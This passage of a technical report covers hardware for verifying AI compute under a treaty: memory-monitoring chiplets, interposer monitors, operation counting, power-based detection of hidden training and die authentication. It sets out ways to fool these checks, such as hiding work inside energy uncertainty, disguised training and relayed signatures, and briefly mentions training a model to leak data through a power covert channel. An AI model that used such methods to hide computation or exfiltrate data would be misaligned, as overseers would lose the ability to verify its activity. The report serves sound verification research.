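Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* places the security die where it could observe most of the data in an AI workload. An open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM would monitor the traffic between the memory and the compute die. HBM holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and, during training, the gradients that determine the adjustments. Petrie proposes that the chiplet use memory snapshots, the GPU's instructions, or random checks of computations and data transfers to attest to a workload.

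Petrie and Aarne explain how snapshots could work, based on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. At random times, the security hardware computes and stores a hash of the memory's contents. During a later audit, the owner hands over complete snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that led from one snapshot to the next. The hashes prevent the owner from inventing a different history, but the auditors do see the model.

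Snapshots need not slow the accelerator much. Reading a 36-gigabyte stack at 2 terabytes per second takes 18 milliseconds. The accelerator would have to pause during the read so that the contents did not change. If the hashing circuit could process only 100 gigabytes per second, the pause would last 0.36 seconds. One such pause every hour would take up a ten-thousandth of the accelerator's time.

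Instruction logs would record what happened between snapshots. A GPU fetches short programs called kernels from memory and runs them. Each kernel performs an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run ten kernels per second and that a kilobyte could describe each one. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte to its joint log every second, far too much for each device to keep a copy, so the devices would have to summarise the log as they went. The log would also record only what the compute die fetched, so the verifier would have to trust the compute die to execute those instructions and no others.

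Random rechecking removes some of the need for that trust. The owner declares an operation, and the chiplet reads its inputs and result from memory and recomputes a small, randomly chosen part of the result. For example, multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but checking one number in the result takes only about 16,000. If the owner had falsified one number in a thousand, 100 random checks would miss the fraud about 90 per cent of the time. If the chiplet made 100 checks on each of 1,000 such multiplications, the chance of missing the fraud every time would be negligible. Petrie and Aarne would like the security processor to be able to redo the work of one of the 192 processing blocks in a Blackwell GPU, which would take about half a per cent of that GPU's computing power.

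Checking the compute die's work by recomputing it on the chiplet raises several practical problems. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results because of rounding, so the chiplet would need a tolerance that a cheat could not exploit. Intermediate results often stay in the compute die's caches, so the chiplet would have to recompute the whole chain of operations between one memory access and the next. Accelerators also spread large matrices across all their memory stacks, so the chiplets under different stacks would have to exchange data.

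The owner might also program the compute die to encrypt everything it writes to memory, which would hide the data from a chiplet. Petrie and Aarne consider such encryption as a way to protect data, and estimate that it would take about 11 per cent of an H100's computing power. However, encrypted contents would not match any declared operation, so a verifier could treat memory that the owner cannot explain as a violation.

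The chiplet's ability to block work depends on its wiring. If every memory signal passes through its logic, it can block reads and writes, leaving the compute die with only its own small caches. If the signals run straight through the chiplet's silicon and its logic only taps them, removing the chiplet would cut off the memory, but disabling its logic would not. Only the first arrangement is an interlock, and it has to handle the full data rate, whereas a tap could sample a small fraction of the data. *Accelerate AI Workloads with Rambus HBM4E Memory Controller* (Cox, 2026) gives the full rate as 4.1 terabytes per second for each stack of the coming HBM4E generation, or more than 32 terabytes per second for an accelerator with eight stacks.

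Petrie lists three advantages: the chiplet has direct access to system memory, the HBM standard makes it compatible with several leading accelerators, and the chiplet's position makes tampering difficult. The chiplet is meant to give trustworthy guarantees without relying on the integrity of the compute die. Rechecking comes close to this for declared work, because it can find a wrong result in memory whatever the compute die reports, but it does not rule out other work on the compute die.

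All of this is a proposal. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues still listed developing an open-source guarantee processor as future research, and suggested extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are existing open designs for roots of trust. Petrie and Aarne wrote that year that HBM had little or no programmable computing ability, though memory makers were trying to add it. The power-measuring flexHEG prototype does not read memory traffic.

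### Links between compute dies and the active interposer

When an accelerator has two or more compute dies, they exchange partial results over links inside the package. A security die on such a link could read those results and stop the dies from working together, but each die might still work alone with its own memory stacks. The most detailed engineering work on monitoring traffic between dies is on active interposers for general-purpose processors.

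Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues proposed circuits called transaction monitors in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) and developed them further in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020). Their test system has 64 ARM Cortex-M0 cores, simple processors of the kind used in small devices, with 16 on each of four chiplets. Another four chiplets hold a megabyte of memory each. All the connections between the chiplets run through the interposer, with a transaction monitor in front of each memory chiplet.

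The monitor checks each request against its list of permissions and can also block particular data, such as a secret key, from reaching shared memory. If a request is forbidden, the monitor returns a general error message that does not reveal whether the address is in use, and it alerts a trusted core in the interposer. In one simulation, the monitor stopped one core from overwriting another's result while the cores computed a mathematical transform together.

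Transaction monitors do not cover the messages that keep caches consistent. Processor cores keep local copies of data, and when one core changes its copy, coherence messages mark the other copies as out of date. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) showed how these messages could leak data. In the paper's simulation, a spy program in one chiplet wrote to a chosen sequence of addresses, and a hardware Trojan (a hidden malicious circuit) in another chiplet read the sequence from the resulting coherence messages. The attack leaked about 4 megabits per second without violating any memory permission.

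Chacon and colleagues responded with coherence message checkers. A checker where each chiplet joins the interposer verifies the sender's identity, the message type and the address, and any violation halts the whole system. Other checkers at the memory controllers prevent notifications from reaching chiplets without permission to access the memory concerned. The permission table holds two bits per chiplet for each of 64 memory regions, and its 12 copies take up only 1.5 kilobytes in total.

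The average slowdown of about 4 per cent comes from this second design. Chacon and colleagues simulated eight chiplets with eight RISC-V cores each, running programs from the SPEC 2006 benchmark suite. The interposer ran at 250 megahertz, a quarter of the cores' speed. Some programs hardly slowed down, but sphinx3, a speech-recognition program, slowed by about 27 per cent. It failed to find its data in the second-level cache 68 per cent of the time, so many more of its requests had to cross the interposer. Adding more message queues to the network reduced the average slowdown to about 2 per cent.

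The area and power figures come from chip layouts. The 2019 design had an interposer made on a 65-nanometre process, and its security circuits increased power by 14.1 per cent and lengthened the slowest signal path by 20.2 per cent. The 2020 version had a 90-nanometre interposer, and its security circuits increased power by 13 per cent, the slowest path by 1 per cent and the area of the logic circuits by 9 per cent. No die had to become larger, because the interposer had unused space. Each doubling of the number of rules roughly doubled most of these increases.

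*2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) reports the power saving, and an 18.5 per cent reduction in total silicon, relative to a design with a passive interposer, which leaves the network and voltage regulation to the chiplets. The 2020 comparison is between two designs with active interposers, so it gives a better estimate of the overhead from the checks themselves. All these results are from simulations and layouts, and none of the papers reports a manufactured device.

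The simulations by Chacon and colleagues are a poor guide to how much monitoring HBM would slow an accelerator. The wider of the two links they simulated, 128 bits at 250 megahertz, carries 4 gigabytes per second, and one HBM4E stack would need about a thousand such links. Delay would also have a different effect, because the simulated cores wait for each memory request to finish, whereas a GPU has thousands of threads and switches to others while some are waiting. Extra delay might therefore slow an accelerator less than it slowed the sphinx3 benchmark, but any loss of bandwidth would directly slow the many AI tasks that are limited by memory speed.

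The traffic also differs. In the simulated systems, each request crosses a network in the interposer and identifies its sender. HBM is wired directly to a memory controller on the compute die, and its commands specify only where in the memory to read or write, so a checker on those wires would have no sender to verify.

More fundamentally, these circuits enforce access rights, and a forbidden training run need not violate any, because it uses memory the accelerator is allowed to use. To verify an AI agreement, an interposer would have to count or sample permitted traffic, which nobody in this line of research has tested. The 2020 paper also assumes a trusted environment and excludes physical attacks by the system's users, who would be the main suspects under a treaty.

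### Traffic leaving the package

Large training runs depend on traffic between packages. An accelerator performing 10^16 operations per second would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations on its own. A die that controlled every connection out of the package could therefore keep an accelerator out of a large training run, though it could not stop the accelerator from running in isolation.

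A die that monitored traffic between accelerators would also provide information that a monitor on one accelerator's memory could not. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in a cluster may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications, and that only the flow of data between them shows the larger job. Protecting this traffic also takes less computing power than protecting memory traffic. The pair estimate that encrypting all the data on an H100's links to neighbouring accelerators would take about 3 per cent of its computing power, and encrypting its connection to the wider network would take about 0.5 per cent.

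Encryption would let the security dies control which accelerators belong to a cluster. Before a job starts, the owner declares which accelerators will send data to which others. Each die looks up the public keys of its declared partners, either in a local table or by asking an outside body that can refuse the connection. It then creates a session key and sends each partner an encrypted copy. Accelerators outside the group receive only unreadable data. Because each sender uses one session key for all its partners, a single compromised die could read or forge traffic from every sender whose key it holds.

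Petrie and Aarne use the same channels to count the operations behind a trained model:

1. After the accelerator's memory has lost its contents, its die starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. The die adds its own accelerator's operations to that count. Performance counters, instruction logs or power readings could supply the number.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data, the die attaches a list of every accelerator that could have contributed to the data, with the latest known count for each.
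4. The receiving die merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each accelerator.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. A list of counts for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange, but sending it would take about a quarter of a millisecond at 128 gigabytes per second. If messages were short and frequent, the dies would probably have to send only the changes to the list.

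An owner could try to evade the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data and certify its hash, or that the dies could accept outside data only after a long wait. If each job could use at most 10^26 operations and outside data had to wait three months, reaching 10^27 through successive jobs would take about 30 months.

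The scheme fails if data can leave by another route, even a slow port for debugging or management. At one gigabit per second, a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take less than five hours to copy. A link this slow could not keep accelerators working together during training, but it could move a half-trained model between jobs.

Verifiers can also monitor external traffic from outside the package. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that relies mainly on taps on network cables, so that the two sides need no chip that both trust. A die in the package, however, could read the data before it reaches any wiring that the owner can easily change.

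### The limited view of a security chiplet

*2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) raises the objection that other dies could send messages around a separate security chiplet. The review considers a commercial setting, where the threat is a malicious supplier among several, or an untrusted factory that compromises the security chiplet itself. The objection is stronger in a treaty, because a state that makes its own accelerators could design all the other dies, and the network between them, to bypass the security chiplet.

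The wiring could leave the traffic no route except through the security chiplet. Nabeel and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a separate chiplet used this way could do the work of their active interposer. The interposer could then be passive, with no circuits in which to hide a Trojan, and a bypass would require extra wires that an inspector might find. They warned that bandwidth could be a problem, and the 2020 paper calls such a chiplet a bottleneck. This is a serious difficulty for memory traffic, at tens of terabytes per second, but less so for traffic leaving the package.

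The verifier could also have the die certify less. To enforce a cap on large training runs, the die may not need to observe everything inside the package if it controls every exit from the package and can count or bound the work done inside. This would not help enforce a rule against work that fits inside one package, such as running a small forbidden model.

Independent evidence offers some further protection. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several data sources, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. A die might compare the declared operations with samples from memory, network traffic and power readings. This is weaker than an interlock because the die would detect a bypass only if the hidden work left a trace in one of those sources.

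Moving the security circuits into the interposer would not give a complete view either. Chacon and colleagues exclude attacks between cores on the same chiplet, because those messages never reach the interposer. A monitor stacked on a processor could receive internal signals, but according to the 2020 paper, an earlier design of this kind relied on connections built into the processor it monitored. If the processor's maker had tampered with those connections, the monitor could fail entirely. A security die bonded to an accelerator's compute die would have the same weakness.

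## Can power and activity readings reveal how much AI computation was done?

Every operation on a compute die uses energy, even if its data never leaves the die. A security die that measured power could therefore detect work that does not show up in memory or network traffic. Estimating the number of operations from the energy used is much harder, because the energy per operation varies widely and the owner controls most of what affects it.

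### Sensors on a shared power supply

A package that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts takes in 1,250 amperes, so a resistance of just 20 millionths of an ohm between the board's regulators and the dies lowers the voltage by 25 millivolts, or about 3 per cent. Sudden changes in current cause further brief dips, called droops. A security die with its own regulator could still measure these voltage changes through a sensing connection to the compute die's supply.

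Two simple circuits, a ring oscillator and a counter, can together measure the voltage. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The odd number keeps the loop from settling, so it oscillates, and it slows down when the voltage falls. The counter records the number of cycles in a fixed time. If the oscillator ran at 1 gigahertz, the counter would record 1,000 cycles in a microsecond, or about 970 during a 3 per cent voltage droop if the speed fell in proportion.

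A time-to-digital converter responds faster. It sends a pulse down a chain of gates and records how far the pulse has travelled by the next clock tick. The pulse passes fewer gates when the voltage is low. The circuit can take a reading every clock cycle, possibly hundreds of millions per second. Temperature and ageing also change the speed of both circuits, so the die would need a temperature sensor and a stable reference for calibration.

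To calculate power, the die also needs the current, which it could work out from the voltage drop across a known resistance. It would have to do this for every supply line, because the compute dies, memory and links usually have separate ones. Temperature is a rough check, since almost all the electricity becomes heat, but it changes slowly and depends on cooling that the owner controls. A detector on a link could measure how often the link is active without reading the data, but this would show how much data moved, not how much arithmetic the accelerator did.

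The compute die could report its own count. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and memory accesses, but considers them the weakest option against cheating because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

### From energy to a ceiling on operations

A package that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses 3.6 megajoules. At an illustrative 0.5 picojoules per operation, that is enough for at most 7.2 × 10^18 operations. A chip that needed only 0.25 picojoules per operation could do up to 1.44 × 10^19 with the same energy.

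Energy readings could help enforce a cap on large training runs. At 0.5 picojoules per operation, a run of 10^26 operations needs at least 14 gigawatt-hours, which is what 20,000 packages drawing 1 kilowatt each use in 29 days. A cluster that used less energy cannot have completed the run, while one that used more may have completed it or may have spent the energy on something else. The verifier has to calculate this threshold from the lowest energy per operation that the chip can achieve, because a typical value would overstate the energy needed and could clear an owner who had broken the cap.

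Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how widely the energy per operation varies on Nvidia's A100. They multiplied matrices in five number formats, with different input values and memory arrangements. The last column applies their results to the 3.6 megajoules above:

| Work on an A100 | Energy per operation | Operations in 3.6 MJ |
|---|---|---|
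| 32-bit numbers, most expensive inputs | 19.5 pJ | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| 16-bit numbers, most expensive inputs | 2.19 pJ | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| 16-bit numbers, cheapest inputs | 1.10 pJ | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| 8-bit integers, all zeros | 0.79 pJ | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Input values changed it by a factor of nearly two, because transistors use energy when they switch, and few switch when processing a stream of zeros. These figures include the chip's baseline power. Each additional 8-bit operation added only about 0.53 picojoules, close to the illustrative value.

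Useful work takes more energy per operation than multiplying zeros. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model with mostly 8-bit arithmetic, each additional operation took 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules. A ceiling on computation based on the energy used to multiply zeros could therefore be about five times too high for real work.

Low utilisation widens the gap further, because a chip waiting for data still draws power. The A100 drew 63 to 96 watts when idle. If 200 of the 1,000 watts in the example were overhead, the ceiling would fall to 5.8 × 10^18 operations. However, the verifier could subtract only overhead it could establish independently.

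Each chip generation also needs its own calibration. Dividing rated power by peak 16-bit speed gives about 1.3 picojoules per operation for the A100 and 0.7 for the H100.

### Hiding work within the same energy

An owner can exploit this range. Suppose the owner declares a 16-bit job, and the verifier knows the number of declared operations and the total energy but not the input values. The verifier has to accept any total that an honest but energy-hungry version of the job could have reached. The owner can run the job as cheaply as possible and use the remaining energy for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit in a formula that amounts to this:

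hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

On the A100, the uncertainty for each declared operation is 1.09 picojoules, and a hidden 8-bit operation may use as little as 0.51, so each declared operation can mask the energy use of about two hidden ones. The overhead has an uncertainty of 41 watts, which can mask further hidden operations equal to 26 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared job uses 42 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity and the hidden work equals 116 per cent of it. This is possible because the A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

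That bound assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheater at once. In an actual test, an honest run used inputs that take more energy to process, while a cheating run used inputs that take less and filled the spare time with 8-bit work. The cheating run passed the energy check while hiding work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity.

The verifier could rerun the declared job, with its real inputs, on trusted hardware. This would lower the bound from 116 to 34 per cent if the two machines' energy use per operation differed by no more than 0.05 picojoules. But energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, and an outside power meter does not measure the voltage at the chip. Without that measurement, the bound stays near 100 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues write that no verifier can yet observe the operating point reliably.

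A security die in the package could measure the supply voltage next to the compute die, which might reveal how much computation was done. This proximity is probably the best technical reason to put the sensor there. The measurement would be less useful if the compute die had its own internal regulators, because the voltage at the transistors could then differ from the voltage at the sensor.

The bound falls to 5.9 per cent if we also assume that hidden work uses as much energy as the language-model tests and that the chip's overhead stays within the range for a chip already in use. If that figure held across a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the owner could still hide as much work as 5,900 of them can do. All these values come from one GPU model, and the energy readings came from the GPU's own counter.

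### Recognising training from the shape of the signal

Changes in power over time provide information missing from the total. In each step of training, the accelerator runs the model forwards, works backwards to calculate corrections, and updates the weights. Memory speed limits the update, so power briefly drops. Inference, the use of a finished model, does not include this update.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and sampled it about 10 million times per second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data.

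Readings taken only once per second can also reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine built-in GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use, to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. This approach depends on hardware that stops the owner from forging the readings.

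Accuracy falls when the owner disguises the work. Rahman and Tajdari report accuracy of 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest unfamiliar cases. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each with a classifier that had not trained on that disguise. It caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of them. The fourth was diluted LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and surrounds each update with inference. The classifier caught only 48 to 88 per cent of this training, depending on the model. Adding a test for the brief drop in power raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown.

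The verifier could instead learn the pattern of the permitted work and flag anything else. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sampling the supply current of an H200 about 200,000 times per second while it ran a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce more than 11,000 false alarms per hour. The GPU was idle for most of the test, so the false-alarm rate during inference is very uncertain.

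This method also depends on a reference recording that nobody has tampered with. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in one run that shared the GPU with inference, and no alarm revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with hidden training of their own.

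### Inside the package or on the board

All these experiments measured power outside the package or used the GPU's own readings, so the evidence for a sensor inside the package is indirect. The power-measuring flexHEG prototype does not provide direct evidence either, because Petrie and Aarne describe it as an added component that measures from outside. They consider power readings hard to falsify without physical changes.

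Faster sampling would be only a minor benefit of moving the meter inside the package. Gargiulo and Kulp found almost all the useful signal below 20 kilohertz, and their accuracy was still about 95 per cent at 38,000 samples per second. A board-level meter can easily sample that fast, and it is easier to calibrate and replace.

The sensor's position matters more. An owner could put batteries or capacitors between an outside meter and the accelerator to smooth the signal. A sensor next to the compute die would be downstream of most such equipment. It could also measure current that an outside probe misses, such as the power that entered through the GPU's circuit-board slot in Kimpson's test. But the owner would still control the regulators on the board, and the compute die's designer could leave a supply line unmonitored.

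Much slower meters may be enough to detect large runs. Accelerators that train a model together alternate between calculation and communication, often about once per second, so the whole data centre's power use rises and falls. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs using a meter that took at least two readings per second. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small training tests, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. The simulations did not include energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which would erase the signal.

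### Treaty questions that power readings can answer

Power readings can show whether an accelerator is idle or busy, unless the owner keeps it busy all the time with pointless work. They can also give a rough upper limit on how much computation it did, and reveal that its behaviour does not match its declaration. Such a mismatch is a reason to investigate. Kimpson's monitor flagged undeclared non-AI work almost as consistently as it flagged training, and it flagged training runs that discarded every update and so produced no model.

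The readings cannot give an exact operation count or show which data trained a model, and one package's power cannot show which larger job the work belonged to. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine sensors with partial reruns of the declared work, to check that the declared computation adds up to the expected total. The verifier also needs to predict a workload's best possible efficiency and power use, to distinguish an inefficient job from an efficient one with hidden work running beside it. Baker and colleagues list this prediction as an open problem.

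### Secrets in the power signal

A sensor good enough to recognise training may also reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered neural networks' structure and weights from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each piece of text, so which experts are active gives clues to the text. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, a research agenda, suggests using power fluctuations or radio signals to observe that pattern. It also proposes training a model to leak information deliberately, which would turn the sensor into a covert channel for sending data out.

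The security die could reduce this risk by analysing the readings itself and sending out only a short result. Ten million 16-bit readings per second is 160 megabits per second, while a yes-or-no verdict every five seconds is 0.2 bits per second. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a similar limit for whole server racks and concludes that affordable components could hold unmonitored leakage to on the order of kilobits per second. Even 1 kilobit per second is about 11 megabytes per day, which is very little compared with a large model's weights but enough for encryption keys or a great deal of text.

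Sharing a power supply also puts the security die's secrets at risk. Researchers have used ring oscillators and time-to-digital converters to recover encryption keys from neighbouring circuits on the same supply. A state that designed its own compute die could build in such sensors and try to recover the security die's signing key. Petrie and Aarne therefore require the security processor to perform its cryptography without revealing information through timing or power use.

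## How would the dies in one package authenticate each other?

A security die that uses counter values or firmware records from a compute die needs evidence that the data came from that die, not from a substitute or from equipment the owner has wired into the link. Servers have the same problem on the circuit board, where a processor must distinguish a genuine network card from a counterfeit. The usual solution is to give each component a private key and have it sign data.

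The industry body DMTF publishes the main standard for this, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) says SPDM's two main goals are to attest a device's identity and firmware and to secure communication over any kind of connection. Two dies in a package could therefore use it, just as two cards in a server could. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

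### The start-up exchange

Suppose that a security die is checking a compute die. With the messages in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), the exchange could go as follows:

1. At the factory, the compute die receives or generates a private key. An authority signs a certificate that links the matching public key to this die.
2. At power-up, the two dies agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms.
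3. The compute die sends its certificate, along with the certificate of the authority that signed it, and so on up to a root. The security die checks each signature, starting from a root key that it already stores.
4. The security die sends a random number. The compute die signs it together with a record of the earlier messages. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer, and the record reveals any attempt to push the two dies towards a weaker algorithm.
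5. The compute die sends signed measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. The security die compares them with a list of approved values.
6. The dies exchange temporary public values, from which each calculates the same secret. The secret itself never crosses the wires. The dies use it to derive session keys, which protect their later messages.

The compute die can check the security die in the same way. During a session, regular heartbeat messages show that the other side is still connected, and the dies can change their keys without restarting. In December, DMTF (2025) announced a separate specification that lets a device check whether the sender of a request has permission to make it. With this, a compute die could obey a halt command from the security die and ignore the same command from anything else.

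Some chips tie the key itself to the firmware by deriving it from a permanent secret and a hash of the first code they load. Altered code produces a different key, for which the chip has no valid certificate. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, derives its identity this way every time it starts and also collects measurements from the rest of the chip.

Parts of this exchange are already in commercial use. NVIDIA (2025) lists SPDM commands for its networking devices that cover certificates, challenges and measurements, but not the key exchange in step 6. These devices can therefore identify themselves and report their firmware, but they do not use SPDM to protect the traffic that follows.

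### What a valid signature proves

A valid answer in step 4 proves only that something with access to the private key took part in the exchange. The die doing the work may not be the one with the key. An owner could, for example, install a modified compute die and leave the genuine one powered but idle elsewhere in the package. The modified die would forward each challenge to the genuine die and pass back the answer. The session keys would stop the modified die from forging later messages, but it could train a model while the genuine die truthfully reported being idle.

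Rambus, which sells security circuits, points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets* that an attacker may substitute a malicious chiplet if the dies encrypt their link without properly checking each other's identities. Tying the session key to a certificate protects against this, but only for traffic that passes through the security die.

Another weakness is that the compute die makes the measurements in step 5 itself. A designer who wanted to cheat could give a die a genuine key and make it always report the approved hash. Authentication therefore protects mainly against outsiders who swap dies or tamper with wires, and offers little protection against the company that designed the compute die or a state that controls that company.

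### What UCIe specifies

SPDM defines messages but not the wires that carry them. DMTF and the UCIe Consortium planned to define how DMTF's management messages, which can include SPDM, would travel over UCIe's sideband (DMTF, 2023).

UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), a conference tutorial, describes the security that the consortium wanted. One main die, the anchor, has a full root of trust that starts the package securely and checks the other dies. Each of the other dies has a smaller root of trust, "RoT-Lite", which manages local keys and enforces policies from the anchor. Secret keys must never cross a link unencrypted. According to the tutorial, opening a package exposes the wires between the dies, though the dies' circuits stay covered, and an attacker already knows where those wires are.

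The compute die is the obvious anchor in an accelerator. A treaty would need the security die to be the anchor instead, or at least to have its own root of trust that does not depend on the anchor.

UCIe 2.0 made its management features optional, according to a UCIe Consortium white paper. An amendment, summarised in the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications*, added more detailed security rules. Each chiplet gets a hardened module called a Chiplet Trust Agent, and one component in the package acts as Security Director. The director and the agents derive shared keys, which the director uses to check that each chiplet is in the expected state at start-up and during operation. The amendment defines standard states for a chiplet's life from manufacture to disposal. It also lets the director see and control access to each chiplet's test and debugging ports, through which an owner might otherwise read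 keys or alter data.

These checks use HMAC, which computes a short tag from a message and a shared secret key. HMAC needs far less circuitry than public-key signatures, which suits the consortium's 2023 aim of managing chiplets without putting a processor in each one. However, anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also create one, so a foreign inspector could not accept the tags as evidence. The security die would have to act as director, check the tags itself, and sign a report with its own private key.

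UCIe's protection for the main data link is less clear. *Why Electrical Design Matters in Chiplet Architectures* (Bhatnagar, Mota and Neustadter, 2025) describes "security hooks" in the standard for authentication and encrypted communication, and says that the standard supports encryption with the widely used AES cipher. The consortium's feature lists, up to UCIe 4.0, do not mention encryption of the main link. UCIe 4.0's protection for management channels detects changes but does not guarantee secrecy. Most likely, UCIe can carry encrypted data but leaves the encryption to the protocol above it. Designers could use PCIe's encryption feature, but a private protocol would have only the protection that its designer added.

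Bhatnagar and colleagues also count scrambling as a defence. Scrambling mixes the bits on each wire, mainly for electrical reasons. It follows a fixed pattern in the specification, so anyone with a copy could reverse it.

The standard also leaves whoever builds the package to decide which root certificates the director stores, which firmware it approves, and whether a failed check stops the accelerator or only goes into the log.

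### Central and distributed trust

In *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, a 2026 Semiconductor Engineering article promoting Rambus products, Rambus proposes that a main security chiplet decide which identities, firmware versions and debugging requests to accept. Every other chiplet would have a lighter root of trust that stores its keys, checks its firmware and sets up protected links. Rambus argues that attackers would otherwise enter through the weakest chiplet, and that separate policies in each chiplet would leave gaps. The argument is reasonable, but the article gives no figures for latency or area.

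Intel has been developing a dedicated security chiplet of roughly this kind. *Configurable Cryptographic Controller Die (C3D)* (Eames, 2025) describes a die of about 4 by 2 millimetres, or about 1 per cent of the area of an H100's compute die. The design includes a small processor, tamper sensors and two slots of reprogrammable logic for new encryption algorithms. Intel also plans to support UCIe and to give customers open access to the hardware design. In April 2025 the project was at technology readiness level 2, meaning a concept without a working prototype, though Intel had completed a test chip of the underlying processor.

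C3D would be a useful starting point for auditors, but Intel wants the customer to have complete control over the final implementation. Under a treaty, the customer is the party under inspection, so both sides would need to approve any change to the reprogrammable logic.

In 2024, Sami and colleagues proposed another dedicated module, PQC-HI. It uses post-quantum algorithms, which should remain secure against quantum computers, to authenticate chiplets and exchange keys. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) object in *AuthenTree* that such modules create a single point of trust and become a bottleneck in packages with many chiplets, so they propose a design without a central anchor.

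In AuthenTree, several "integrator" chiplets first check one another. Each remaining chiplet then hashes its identity, which could come from a PUF, together with a fresh random number. The integrators check the result jointly, each holding only a share of the information needed. If a chiplet fails, a different group of integrators repeats the check, over different wires where possible. A chiplet that fails on every route is probably fake, while a failure on only one route suggests a wiring fault.

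| Design | Where trust lies | Time to authenticate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambus | Main security chiplet, with small roots of trust elsewhere | No figure | No figure |
| C3D | Dedicated security chiplet | No figure | About 8 mm² (estimate) |
| PQC-HI | Dedicated module | 1–10 ms | Up to 76,999 look-up tables |
| AuthenTree | Several integrator chiplets | Under 1 µs | About 0.007 mm², or 1,740 look-up tables |

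Look-up tables are the basic units of a programmable chip. The figures for PQC-HI come from Tashdid and colleagues, who did not run the designs side by side. In their simulated layout process for a 14-nanometre chip, AuthenTree increased the area of five small processor designs by 0.48 to 2.02 per cent and their power by at most 1.83 per cent. On a die as large as the H100's, one such circuit would take up less than a hundred-thousandth of the area.

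AuthenTree's speed advantage matters little for an accelerator. Even 10 milliseconds for each of a dozen dies adds only about an eighth of a second to a start-up that may precede weeks of work. AuthenTree is fast partly because it uses a hash function instead of public-key signatures. As a result, it produces a verdict inside the package but no statement that an outsider could check.

The security evaluation is also thin. Tashdid and colleagues changed bits in the input, or left out one integrator's contribution, and confirmed that the resulting hash changed. Any sound hash function would pass that test. A much harder case would be a group of integrators that followed the protocol but deliberately approved a false chiplet. The design also depends on identities being hard to clone, and it includes no way to detect Trojans.

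Distributed trust works only if the participants are independent, and most dies in an accelerator would not be. If a package had one security die plus two compute dies and eight custom memory base dies from the same company, and each die had one vote, the company would outvote the security die ten to one. A central security die that both states have audited is a better fit for a treaty, despite being a single point of failure. The states could reduce that risk by installing two security dies, one from each side, and accepting only reports signed by both. Falsifying a report would then require both dies, though either one could still block reports.

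### Issuing and revoking certificates

Chip companies normally issue the certificates for their own products, so under a treaty, a state could pressure its domestic chipmaker into certifying false dies. A state that ran the only certificate authority could also certify false dies.

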